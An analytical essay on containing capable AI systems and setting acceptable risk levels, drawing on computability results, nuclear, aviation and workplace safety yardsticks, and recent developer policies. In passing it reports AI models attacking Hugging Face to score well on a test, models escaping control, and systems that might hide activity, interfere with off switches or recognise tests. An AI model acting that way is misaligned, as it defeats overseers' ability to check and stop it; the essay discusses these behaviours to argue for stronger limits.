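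Alfonseca and colleagues apply the theorem to a superintelligent machine by assuming that the machine can run any program and that the state of the world can supply any input. They call a machine containable if some control strategy blocks its actions when there is reason to predict harm and allows them otherwise. Under these assumptions, no algorithm can do this in every case.

The requirement to allow every harmless program is very demanding. A checker that refuses every program it can't classify doesn't meet it, even if it never lets a harmful program run. The simplest such checker refuses everything, which is safe but useless. A better one approves the programs it can show to be harmless and refuses the rest. The theorem permits such a checker, but implies that any checker that never approves a harmful program will also refuse some harmless ones.

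*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, likewise distinguishes particular programs from all programs. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras's theorem. Similarly, anyone can see what a program will do if it only prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. CSER adds that engineers could in principle build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, which would make the extra assumption false.

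One of Alfonseca and colleagues' examples has since strengthened this reply. A busy beaver is a simple machine that writes the most symbols possible for a machine of its size before stopping. When Alfonseca and colleagues published, about 40 machines with five internal states appeared to run forever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. Larger machines are much harder to settle. The record six-state machine that Alfonseca and colleagues describe runs for more than $10^{36534}$ steps before it stops, and no single method works for every size.

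Leading AI models are also much harder to check than CSER's one-line program. Engineers can't verify billions of weights one by one, and CSER acknowledges that complex programs may have unintended consequences. Many agents also write and run programs, so stopping them from doing this would make them less useful.

The theorem has less bearing on limits than the paper's title suggests. A harm checker has to predict what a program will do, but a computer with no network connection can't send an email no matter what program it runs. A timer that ends every run also removes the halting problem. In principle, people could even determine whether a program would take a specified harmful step in its first million steps by simulating those steps with the same input. Limits can still fail if people make mistakes in building them, but the theorem doesn't show that they must fail. If anything, it is a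 reason to rely less on prediction and more on limits.

Developers could also accept less than a proof of safety. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate methods might make the error rate as small as people like, though never zero. They also concede that people already run billions of programs without a formal guarantee of safety. Pearson (2016) reported a suggestion that tests could establish with some certainty that an AI would behave well. Alfonseca doubted that anyone could make sure a superintelligent AI would never cause harm. The two views are compatible, because a test can make harm less likely without ruling it out.

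In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for developers to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, detailed arguments from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration because AI models are harder to assess as rigorously. The documents will restrict doubtful systems only if reviewers are willing to refuse a run when the evidence is weak.

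### If people set the goals

Domingos doesn't think a capable system needs much restraint. He argued in his 2015 book that learning systems have no will of their own and pursue the goals people give them. He also thought people could supervise machines far more capable than themselves, because checking a solution is often easier than finding it. A completed sudoku, for example, takes a minute to check however long it took to solve.

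In a related argument in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that intelligence is the ability to find ways of reaching a goal, and that it doesn't bring a wish to dominate. He thought people associate the two because evolution produced both in humans, a competitive species. He also found it implausible that a machine smart enough to overpower humanity would misunderstand a simple request, or that engineers would give it control without testing it first.

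Both are right that intelligence doesn't imply ambition, and the shutdown tests on language models gave little sign of a survival drive. But a system can do harm without ambition. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face to do well on a test that people had set them. Checking the models' answers wouldn't have revealed the attack, because a stolen answer can be correct. People who set a goal usually don't specify how to reach it, and limits can rule out harmful methods that nobody thought to mention.

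Some results are also slow to check. Chemists can quickly measure whether a molecule blocks an enzyme, but learning whether a drug is safe for patients may take years. Pinker's confidence in testing is a reason to begin with limits, since engineers who test a system before giving it control must withhold control until the tests are done.

### The "maximum security prison"

MrLight objected to confinement on the machine's behalf, asking, "Do you want to be born in a maximum security prison?" MrLight also wondered what an AI would think of the people who had put it in jail.

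Prison harms people partly by frustrating their needs and attachments. A drug-design system with no desire to use the internet loses nothing when its makers disconnect it. Nobody knows whether an AI system can have experiences, but if one can, its makers should care whether it suffers. Suffering could be a reason to train it differently or not to build it, but it wouldn't automatically be a reason to connect it to other people's computers.

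Quarantine is a better comparison than prison for restricting such a system. Travellers who may carry a disease have done nothing wrong, but officials can justifiably restrict them for a time to protect others. The risk has to be real, and the restriction has to last no longer than necessary and leave people in decent conditions. If AI systems turned out to have interests, it would be reasonable to restrict them under similar rules. Those rules would allow caution while the risk is unclear, but not permanent confinement for convenience.

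MrLight's worry about the machine's opinion of its makers is a weak reason to give it more freedom, because people would be right to be careful with an AI that would harm them for being careful. But badly chosen limits can encourage bad habits, as OpenAI found when its agents lacked working tools during training. If a company cuts the drug system off from current research, it should at least provide a stored collection of papers, so the system can do its job without breaking the rules.

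MrLight also suggested that humanity may already be destroying itself and that an AI might be its last chance. This is a reason to consider the harm delay could do, as with the patients waiting for the drug. But it justifies removing a limit only if the benefits of acting sooner outweigh the added risk, which MrLight didn't try to show.

### Whether limits would hold

According to MrLight, the only point everyone in the field agrees on is that control becomes harder as intelligence increases. MrLight concluded that an AGI would always find a way out of a box. The escape of OpenAI's models in July somewhat supports this objection.

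But a limit only has to hold against the system that people are about to run, not against every possible system. If a limit works for today's drug-design system but might fail for next year's stronger one, the company can keep using today's until it has a better limit. IANS reports that OpenAI now requires its limits on access to hold even when an agent tries to get around them. This is the right standard for a capable agent, although adopting it doesn't guarantee that OpenAI will meet it.

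An imperfect limit may also slow a system down enough for people to notice what it is doing and stop it. But people may trust the limit too much and run a system they would otherwise have left switched off. If they had good reason to believe that no limit would hold, the sensible course would be not to start the system, rather than to start it without limits.

### Whether rivals would drop them

A company that restricts its systems may lose business to one that doesn't. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed for this pressure by stating that the company might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but only after confirming that the risks had really changed.

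*Should we postpone AGI until we reach safety?*, a forum post in favour of delay, answers that the objection would no longer hold if a treaty affected all parties equally. That is true, but governments would need to agree on a treaty and check that everyone obeyed it. Checking would be easier for large training runs in data centres than for small models on home computers.

Without a treaty, competitive pressure against a limit depends on how much the limit slows a company down. Suppose a company is four months ahead of a rival that would otherwise progress at the same speed (the figures are invented). The rival would need 40 months to catch up if limits slowed the company by 10%, but only eight if they slowed it by half. Competition is therefore a stronger objection to limits that slow a company a lot than to those that barely slow it, such as not letting a drug-design system copy itself.

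Rivals may also limit their own models, because an escaped model can damage the company that built it. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that Anthropic recently cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Other developers may not follow OpenAI and Anthropic. Freely available models are even harder to restrict, because anyone who downloads one can choose what to connect it to and how long to run it.

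## How much risk is acceptable with billions of connected devices

Limits make harm from a capable system less likely, but some risk remains unless people leave the system off. Step 7 of the argument is that people should set the acceptable risk as they would for an irreversible act. MrLight's phrase "small, but not zero" gives little guidance, because it describes the risk of almost everything people do. A useful answer needs a number and a unit, such as one chance in a million per year or per run.

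### Risk, tolerable risk and irreversible loss

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Multiplying the two gives the expected loss, so a 1% chance of losing $1,000 has an expected loss of $10. A tolerable risk is one that a society or regulator accepts in return for a benefit.

In 2001 Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), published *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a framework that distinguishes tolerating a risk from ignoring it. It describes some risks as unacceptable whatever the benefits, and others as so small that they usually need no further action. People tolerate the risks in between for benefits such as jobs and electricity, but they expect someone to assess those risks properly, keep them as low as is reasonably practicable and review them periodically. In June 2025 HSE said it had no intention of changing these principles.

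If an AI system wipes a hospital's records, staff can restore them from a backup, but if a patient dies while the records are missing, that loss is irreversible. HSE requires stricter precautions as uncertainty grows, particularly if the harm would be irreversible or would affect future generations. If the benefits can't justify the risk, HSE considers a ban.

### Yardsticks from other industries

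HSE has put numbers on its framework for risks of death. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has also put numbers on reactor risks, as described in its *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), and aviation regulators use a figure for aircraft systems. A reactor-year is one reactor running for a year.

| Field | Level | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
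| British safety regulation | 1 in 10,000 a year | The highest tolerable risk of death for a member of the public on whom others impose the risk |
| British safety regulation | 1 in a million a year | The risk of death below which HSE usually asks for nothing more |
| British safety regulation | 1 in 5,000 a year | The highest tolerable chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people at one major industrial site |
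| US nuclear power | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | Severe damage to a reactor's core |
| US nuclear power | 1 in a million per reactor-year | A large release of radioactive material |
| Aviation | 1 in a billion per flight hour | Each kind of system failure that would be catastrophic |

These figures are less rigid than they look. HSE says that its upper limits "rarely bite", because most industries do much better and public concern often decides the matter first. The NRC adopted the core-damage figure for a trial period in 1983 but left it out of its final policy in 1986, which said instead that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' risk of accidental death, with a similar limit for cancer. The NRC kept the core-damage figure as a working target, which NRC (1997) describes as a subsidiary objective. In aviation, Sassofia (2024), a training company, explains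 the corresponding term "extremely improbable" as a failure that nobody expects in the entire operational life of all aircraft of one type.

None of the yardsticks applies directly to an AI system that people might be unable to stop. The figures for individual risk work best when deaths are scattered. If a technology had a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing everyone on Earth, each person's annual risk would also be one in a million, which HSE regards as very low. The average would be about 8,000 deaths a year worldwide, but there would be none for a long time and then 8 billion at once.

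HSE's figure for large accidents does take account of many people dying at once. It is based on industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames, whose risk government ministers judged just tolerable after improvements. A 1 in 5,000 chance each year of an accident that kills fifty people is an expected loss of 0.01 deaths a year. For an event that killed 8 billion people to have the same expected loss, its chance would have to be about 1 in 800 billion a year. Nobody could demonstrate a chance that low for any technology, and HSE warns that its figure may not be valid even for a burst dam.

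The yardsticks also depend on knowledge that AI developers lack. AI companies replace their models within months, so much of the evidence about a model is out of date before enough of it has been collected. Engineers have decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail, and those parts don't try to get around safety systems, as an AI might. Even so, the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety warned in 1987 of a "fundamental inability to accurately predict and calculate precise values of risk", and the NRC has never intended its goals to be the sole basis for licensing a reactor.

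A guide to nuclear risk on the website of ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, says that the same limits needn't apply to every industry, but that people always need to be clear about what the risks are and how they compare with others. For AI, that means deciding which unit to measure risk in. Aviation uses flight hours and the nuclear industry uses reactor-years, but AI risk could be measured per device, per run or per model, and the resulting figures would differ enormously.

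### Many small chances

The formula for the drug search also works for risks. If something has an independent chance $p$ of going wrong each time, the probability that it goes wrong at least once in $n$ times is

$$P=1-(1-p)^n$$

Here $(1-p)^n$ is the probability that nothing goes wrong. With a one-in-a-million chance per run, $P$ is about 0.1% over 1,000 runs, 10% over 100,000, 63% over a million and 95% over three million. So a failure can seem negligibly unlikely to each person starting a run and still be almost certain to happen somewhere over millions of runs. Similarly, if a country had 100 reactors that each only just met the core-damage target, the chance of at least one damaged core would be about 1% a year and 33% over 40 years.

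For connected devices, the calculation can start from the total. If there are 20 billion, and people want the yearly chance of any serious event to be at most 1%, the chance per device can be no more than

$$p\approx\frac{0.01}{20{,}000{,}000{,}000}=5\times10^{-13}$$

or 5 in 10 trillion a year. For a device that runs all year, this is about 17 million times stricter than aviation's one in a billion per hour. No manufacturer could show that a doorbell camera met it.

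This result is a weaker argument than it sounds for accepting no risk in a world with so many devices, because it assumes that each device is a separate chance of something going wrong. Devices share software. If 20 billion devices ran 1,000 programs, with 20 million devices on each (invented figures), and a flaw in a program affected every device running it, there would be only 1,000 separate chances.

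When devices share software, failures are rarer but larger. Suppose 20 billion devices each have a one-in-a-million chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, about 20,000 devices fail every year. If the devices are instead split evenly among 1,000 programs, and all the devices on a program fail together, the chance of any failure in a year is about 0.1%, but a failure would take down 20 million devices at once. The average number of failed devices per year is the same in both cases. People can repair 20,000 scattered devices without much trouble, but losing 20 million at once could be a disaster, as the much smaller CrowdStrike outage suggests.

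Aviation engineers have long had to allow for failures that aren't independent. In *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), the US aviation regulator, the FAA, tells designers to assume further failures on the same flight unless their combination with the first is extremely improbable. If each of two engines has a 1 in 100,000 chance of stopping, and the failures are independent, the chance that both stop is 1 in 10 billion. But if one engine failure in 100 has a cause that also stops the other, such as contaminated fuel, the chance is about 1 in 10 million, or 1,000 times higher.

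The number of devices may also be the wrong thing to count. In the shutdown argument, trouble starts with a capable AI system, which might use or damage devices such as cameras. The table shows how much the limit depends on the unit counted. Its yearly totals are invented, except for the number of devices.

| What counts as one chance | Number in a year | Highest chance for each, to keep the total at 1% |
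|---|---|---|
| A connected device | 20 billion | 5 in 10 trillion |
| A run of a capable system | 1 million | 1 in 100 million |
| A widely used program | 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| A newly trained model | 50 | 1 in 5,000 |

For loss of control, the best unit to count is probably something between a run and a model. Counting runs as fully independent would exaggerate their differences, because runs of one model share its weights and a flaw learned in training can appear in many of them, as it did in AISI's tests. Counting only models would miss that runs differ in their tasks and in what they can reach, and that a model that behaves well in a million runs might misbehave in the next.

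The billions of connected devices affect the size of the possible harm more than the chance that it begins. They do make a system more likely to spread once it has begun to copy itself, since more devices may be able to host a copy. But connecting another billion light bulbs to the internet would matter much less than doubling the number of capable systems with open network access. The number of such systems is also far easier to control than the number of light bulbs, at least while most of the systems run in data centres.

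### What a dependable switch is worth

A good off switch reduces the expected loss without making trouble any less likely. If $p$ is the chance of trouble, $s$ is the chance that the switch stops it in time, and $L$ is the loss if nothing does, then

$$\text{expected loss}=p\,(1-s)\,L$$

With a 1% chance of trouble and a loss of 1,000,000 units, the expected loss is 10,000 units without an off switch. It falls to 5,000 if the switch works half the time, and to 100 if it works 99% of the time. If the switch still worked only half the time, developers would have to make trouble 50 times rarer to get from 5,000 to 100, and improving the switch might well be easier.

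But the formula assumes that the switch is equally likely to work in every case. Imagine 100 cases of trouble. Ninety-nine are ordinary faults that would each cost 500,000 units if nobody stopped them, and one is a capable system working against its operators, which would cost 50,500,000. The average is still 1,000,000. If the switch stops all 99 ordinary faults and fails in the remaining case, it has worked 99% of the time. Yet the expected loss is

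$$0.01\times0.01\times50{,}500{,}000=5{,}050$$

which is slightly worse than for a switch that works half the time, whatever the case.

The switch is most likely to fail in the worst cases, because the things that make a case severe also make it hard to stop. A system that can do great damage is more likely to be able to hide its activity or interfere with the switch. If it has spread to many machines, it can do more harm, and there are more copies to find. If hospitals and banks depend on it, its misbehaviour could hurt more people, and officials will hesitate longer before turning it off.

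A long record of successful shutdowns, like a record of successful drills, is therefore weak evidence about the worst cases. Anyone who uses the switch to justify a risk should base $s$ on the severe cases. If they can't estimate $s$ for those cases, they should assume it is low and rely on limits that work without the switch.

### When the estimate itself is wrong

All these calculations need a value for $p$, and the person who estimates it may have made a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed that for very small risks the chance of a mistake can matter more than the estimate. A safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe if its argument is sound, but what people need to know is the probability of the catastrophe. If $q$ is the chance that the argument is flawed, the chance of the catastrophe is

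$$p=(1-q)\,p_{\text{sound}}+q\,p_{\text{flawed}}$$

where $p_{\text{sound}}$ is the chance of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, and $p_{\text{flawed}}$ is the chance if it is flawed. In their example, a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and thinks that even then the catastrophe would have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The second term is one in a million, 1,000 times larger than the report's own figure. Almost all of the risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

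The chance of a serious flaw is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Serious errors also occur when the stakes are known to be high. The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test produced 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the designers had overlooked a reaction in one of the bomb's ingredients.

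Their main example is the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. A study for the RHIC collider in New York used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk of one such disaster below 2 in a billion per year of operation. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. The argument did contain a flaw. It treated the survival of the Earth and other bodies as evidence of safety, but nobody would be alive to observe a world that had been destroyed. The collider had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected this. Their estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year.

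The courts would face the same difficulty. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one physicist put the chance that a black hole from the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster below $10^{-40}$. The chance that a physicist has misunderstood something is far greater than that, so the estimate is not reliable enough to dismiss the danger.

If a risk is estimated at one in a billion, the true risk could be much higher but only very slightly lower. Ord and colleagues accept that for ordinary risks, an error could just as easily go in either direction. They also apply the argument to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that their method was wrong and people should take the report at face value, the combined estimate would be about one in 10 million, still 100 times the report's figure.

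The best protection against a mistake in one safety argument is to have other arguments that don't depend on it. A later study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider argued that they would decay almost at once, that stable ones would probably fail to shed their electric charge, and that stable, neutral ones would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed certain stars. A mistake in one of these arguments would not undermine the others. AI developers could similarly combine evidence that a model can't copy itself, evidence that it isn't inclined to, and limits that would stop it if it tried. But the evidence would be less independent than it looks if it all came from tests that the model could recognize as tests.

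Even modest doubts about an AI safety case can greatly increase the estimated risk. If a safety case puts the risk of a run at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that it contains a serious flaw and a 1% chance of trouble if it does (invented figures), the risk is about 1 in 10,000. A limit of 5 in 10 trillion is therefore out of reach for any single argument. Regulators still need a cut-off. According to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), an NRC proposal would generally let reactor designers leave out events that start less often than once in a million reactor-years. The proposal also requires safety margins and several layers of protection, which would partly compensate for a wrong estimate.

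### Precaution

The precautionary position is that even a fairly low probability of extreme and irreversible harm justifies restraint. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends this principle by comparing AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers warned against launching it. As with AI, the engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on. People often have to work with rough and disputed probabilities because doing nothing is also a choice.

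The usual objection to counting tiny probabilities, known as Pascal's mugging, is that anyone could then block any activity by claiming that it might cause a big enough disaster. Ord and colleagues answer with the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can rule out that this would destroy the world, but there is no known way it could happen, and *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to do it, so the two possibilities cancel out. An unstoppable AI is different because each step towards it has a plausible mechanism, and researchers have observed some of them.

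*Big Bang, Low Bar* adds that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10%. That is about 1% a year, or 100 times HSE's upper limit for risks imposed on the public. Even if Hubinger's figure were 100 times too high, the risk would still be at that limit.

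These estimates are personal judgements, and they cover every way AI might cause extinction, not just the risk from self-copying systems. One person's estimates can also vary widely. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton calling 10% within 20 years a reasonable number and, on another occasion, putting the existential threat above 50%. Franzen is more worried that some people will use AI to oppress and kill others. Still, disagreement among well-informed people about whether a risk is 1% or 50% is hardly a reason to treat it as one in a million.

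Bensinger and colleagues, who include researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, take the strongest precautionary view. They expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods, and call for an aggressive policy response to prevent it. Someone who accepts their estimate doesn't need a precise limit. Even without accepting it, precaution supports strict limits on the few systems that might be impossible to stop, but gives much less reason to restrict a spam filter.

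### Weighing the cost of delay

The alternative is to compare costs and benefits, as British law already requires for ordinary dangers. HSE cites a court case about whether a coal-mining authority should have secured the roof and sides of a mine road. The judges held that the risk had to be weighed against the measures needed to remove it. HSE allows this comparison to deliberately favour safety.

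Delay can also lead to deaths. Skorburg (2026) reports in *Will AI Harm Us?* that by June 2026 Waymo's driverless cars had covered more than 270 million miles, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had on the same roads. If these cars had been kept off the road, people who don't know they avoided a crash would have been injured.

But Waymo's record also supports a cautious start. Skorburg says the company spent more than a decade on the technology before it opened its fully driverless taxi service to the public. Its first deployments had safety drivers and stayed within marked-out parts of suburban Phoenix with simple roads and good weather. The company expanded as the cars proved reliable. A driverless car is a much easier case than an all-purpose learning algorithm, because a crash happens in one place and the company can call back its fleet.

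If postponing a system for a year caused 100,000 deaths (an invented figure) and the feared disaster would kill 8 billion people, the delay would save lives on average if it lowered the chance of disaster by more than 1 in 80,000. Counting future generations would make the required reduction smaller still. But the delay may not lower the chance if nobody improves the safeguards during that year, and the 100,000 deaths would be irreversible. The case for waiting is therefore strongest when developers have a specific problem to fix, such as a containment failure, and weakest when they are only waiting to feel more confident.

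HSE points out that comparing averages also sets no upper limit on risk, so a large enough benefit could justify almost any danger. HSE therefore rules out the highest risks before comparing costs and benefits for the rest.

### Thresholds

To apply such a rule to AI, somebody has to decide where the unacceptable region begins. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), by Koessler and colleagues, distinguishes several kinds of threshold. A risk threshold is a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be, for example a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of losing control of a system. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which stricter rules apply, such as being able to set up a copy of itself on a protected machine. A compute threshold is based on the amount of computing used to train the model.

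Risk thresholds are the most principled kind of limit because they refer to the harm itself, but nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably enough to depend on them. Capabilities are easier to test, though a capability alone is a poor measure of danger. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that companies defined their limits by capability and didn't seem to use risk thresholds. They recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, which companies would then use for their decisions. This is sensible as long as somebody can explain what level of risk each capability threshold corresponds to. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the threshold is strict or lax.

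The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives companies a voluntary way to meet some of their duties under the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to stating what risks they would accept and using that to decide whether to go ahead with a model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the companies choose the acceptable level themselves, but must set measurable criteria in advance. This makes it harder for a company to relax its standard just before a profitable release, but doesn't prevent it from setting a lax one at the start.

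Events in 2026 showed how much depends on what happens after a model reaches a threshold. In August OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out that one of its models had "critical" cyber capabilities, the most dangerous level in its own framework. According to *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, a post by Bilge (2026) for the campaign group ControlAI, the Financial Times reported within days that the company had dismantled the team responsible for judging whether models reach such levels. OpenAI paused some of its work that month, so the threshold had some effect. But an outside regulator would have had less reason to reorganize the assessors just as their judgement became important.

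### Resilience

Thresholds and limits constrain only the developers who follow them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that work even when a dangerous model is in use. They favour a broad range of defences, of which alignment is only one, and argue that resilience, the most neglected, "must become central". They also criticize people who treat slowing AI progress as the main way to keep society safe.

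Resilience reduces $L$ in the formula for expected loss. Measures such as keeping water pumps off the internet would also help against human criminals, so they would be useful even if no AI system ever copied itself. Resilience is also the response best suited to a world of billions of devices, because the number of devices mainly affects how much harm a system could do.

Resilience also has limits. Replacing insecure devices and training staff takes years, while models improve in months. It also works best against harms that leave somebody able to recover. If Bensinger and colleagues are right about superintelligence, spare generators and paper records would make little difference. Kapoor and colleagues expect the pace of human and organizational change to slow AI's effects, which would allow more time to prepare. That is plausible for the spread of useful services but less reassuring about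 an attack, since attackers don't have to wait for their victims to adapt.

Existing benchmarks for acceptable risk are a reasonable rough guide for most systems, because people could contain and repair their failures, and resilience can reduce the risk further. But if a system could plausibly escape every attempt to stop it and do irreparable damage, no available method could show that the risk is low enough. It is then sensible to limit what the system can do and reach, because people can check that more reliably than they can check a probability.

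### Who may accept the risk

A mountaineer can accept a high risk of death because they mostly bear it themselves. HSE similarly suggests that workers might just tolerate a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year, but sets the limit ten times lower for members of the public, who have the risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society". MrLight's choice was much more like running a chemical plant than climbing a mountain, because one person would decide and everyone else would share the danger.

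Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Franzen quotes him as saying that both companies were "gambling with our lives". The complaint is partly about who is making the gamble, whether or not it is a bad one. A company may risk its own money, but it has no similar right to accept a risk of irreversible harm for people who haven't agreed to it, even if its estimate of the risk is correct and most of those people would benefit.

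Asking everybody isn't possible, and a rule that gave each person a veto would stop almost every new technology. Societies usually leave the decision to institutions that answer to the people affected. For Canvey Island, Parliament discussed the risk reports, ministers decided, and residents could vote against those ministers. Public concern can also justify stricter rules than the statistics alone would. After four young people died in a canoeing accident in Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain began licensing companies that run adventure activities, although such deaths had been rare.

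No institution can speak for everyone whom an uncontrollable AI system might harm. A national regulator answers to its own citizens, but the devices and the people who depend on them are all over the world. A regulator's approval is still better than a company approving its own system, especially if the regulator can refuse and has to publish its reasons. An agreement between the countries with most of the largest data centres would come closer to representing everyone. Those countries should also hear from people whom delay would harm, such as patients waiting for a new drug, who have no more say in a decision to hold a system back than other people have in a decision to release it.
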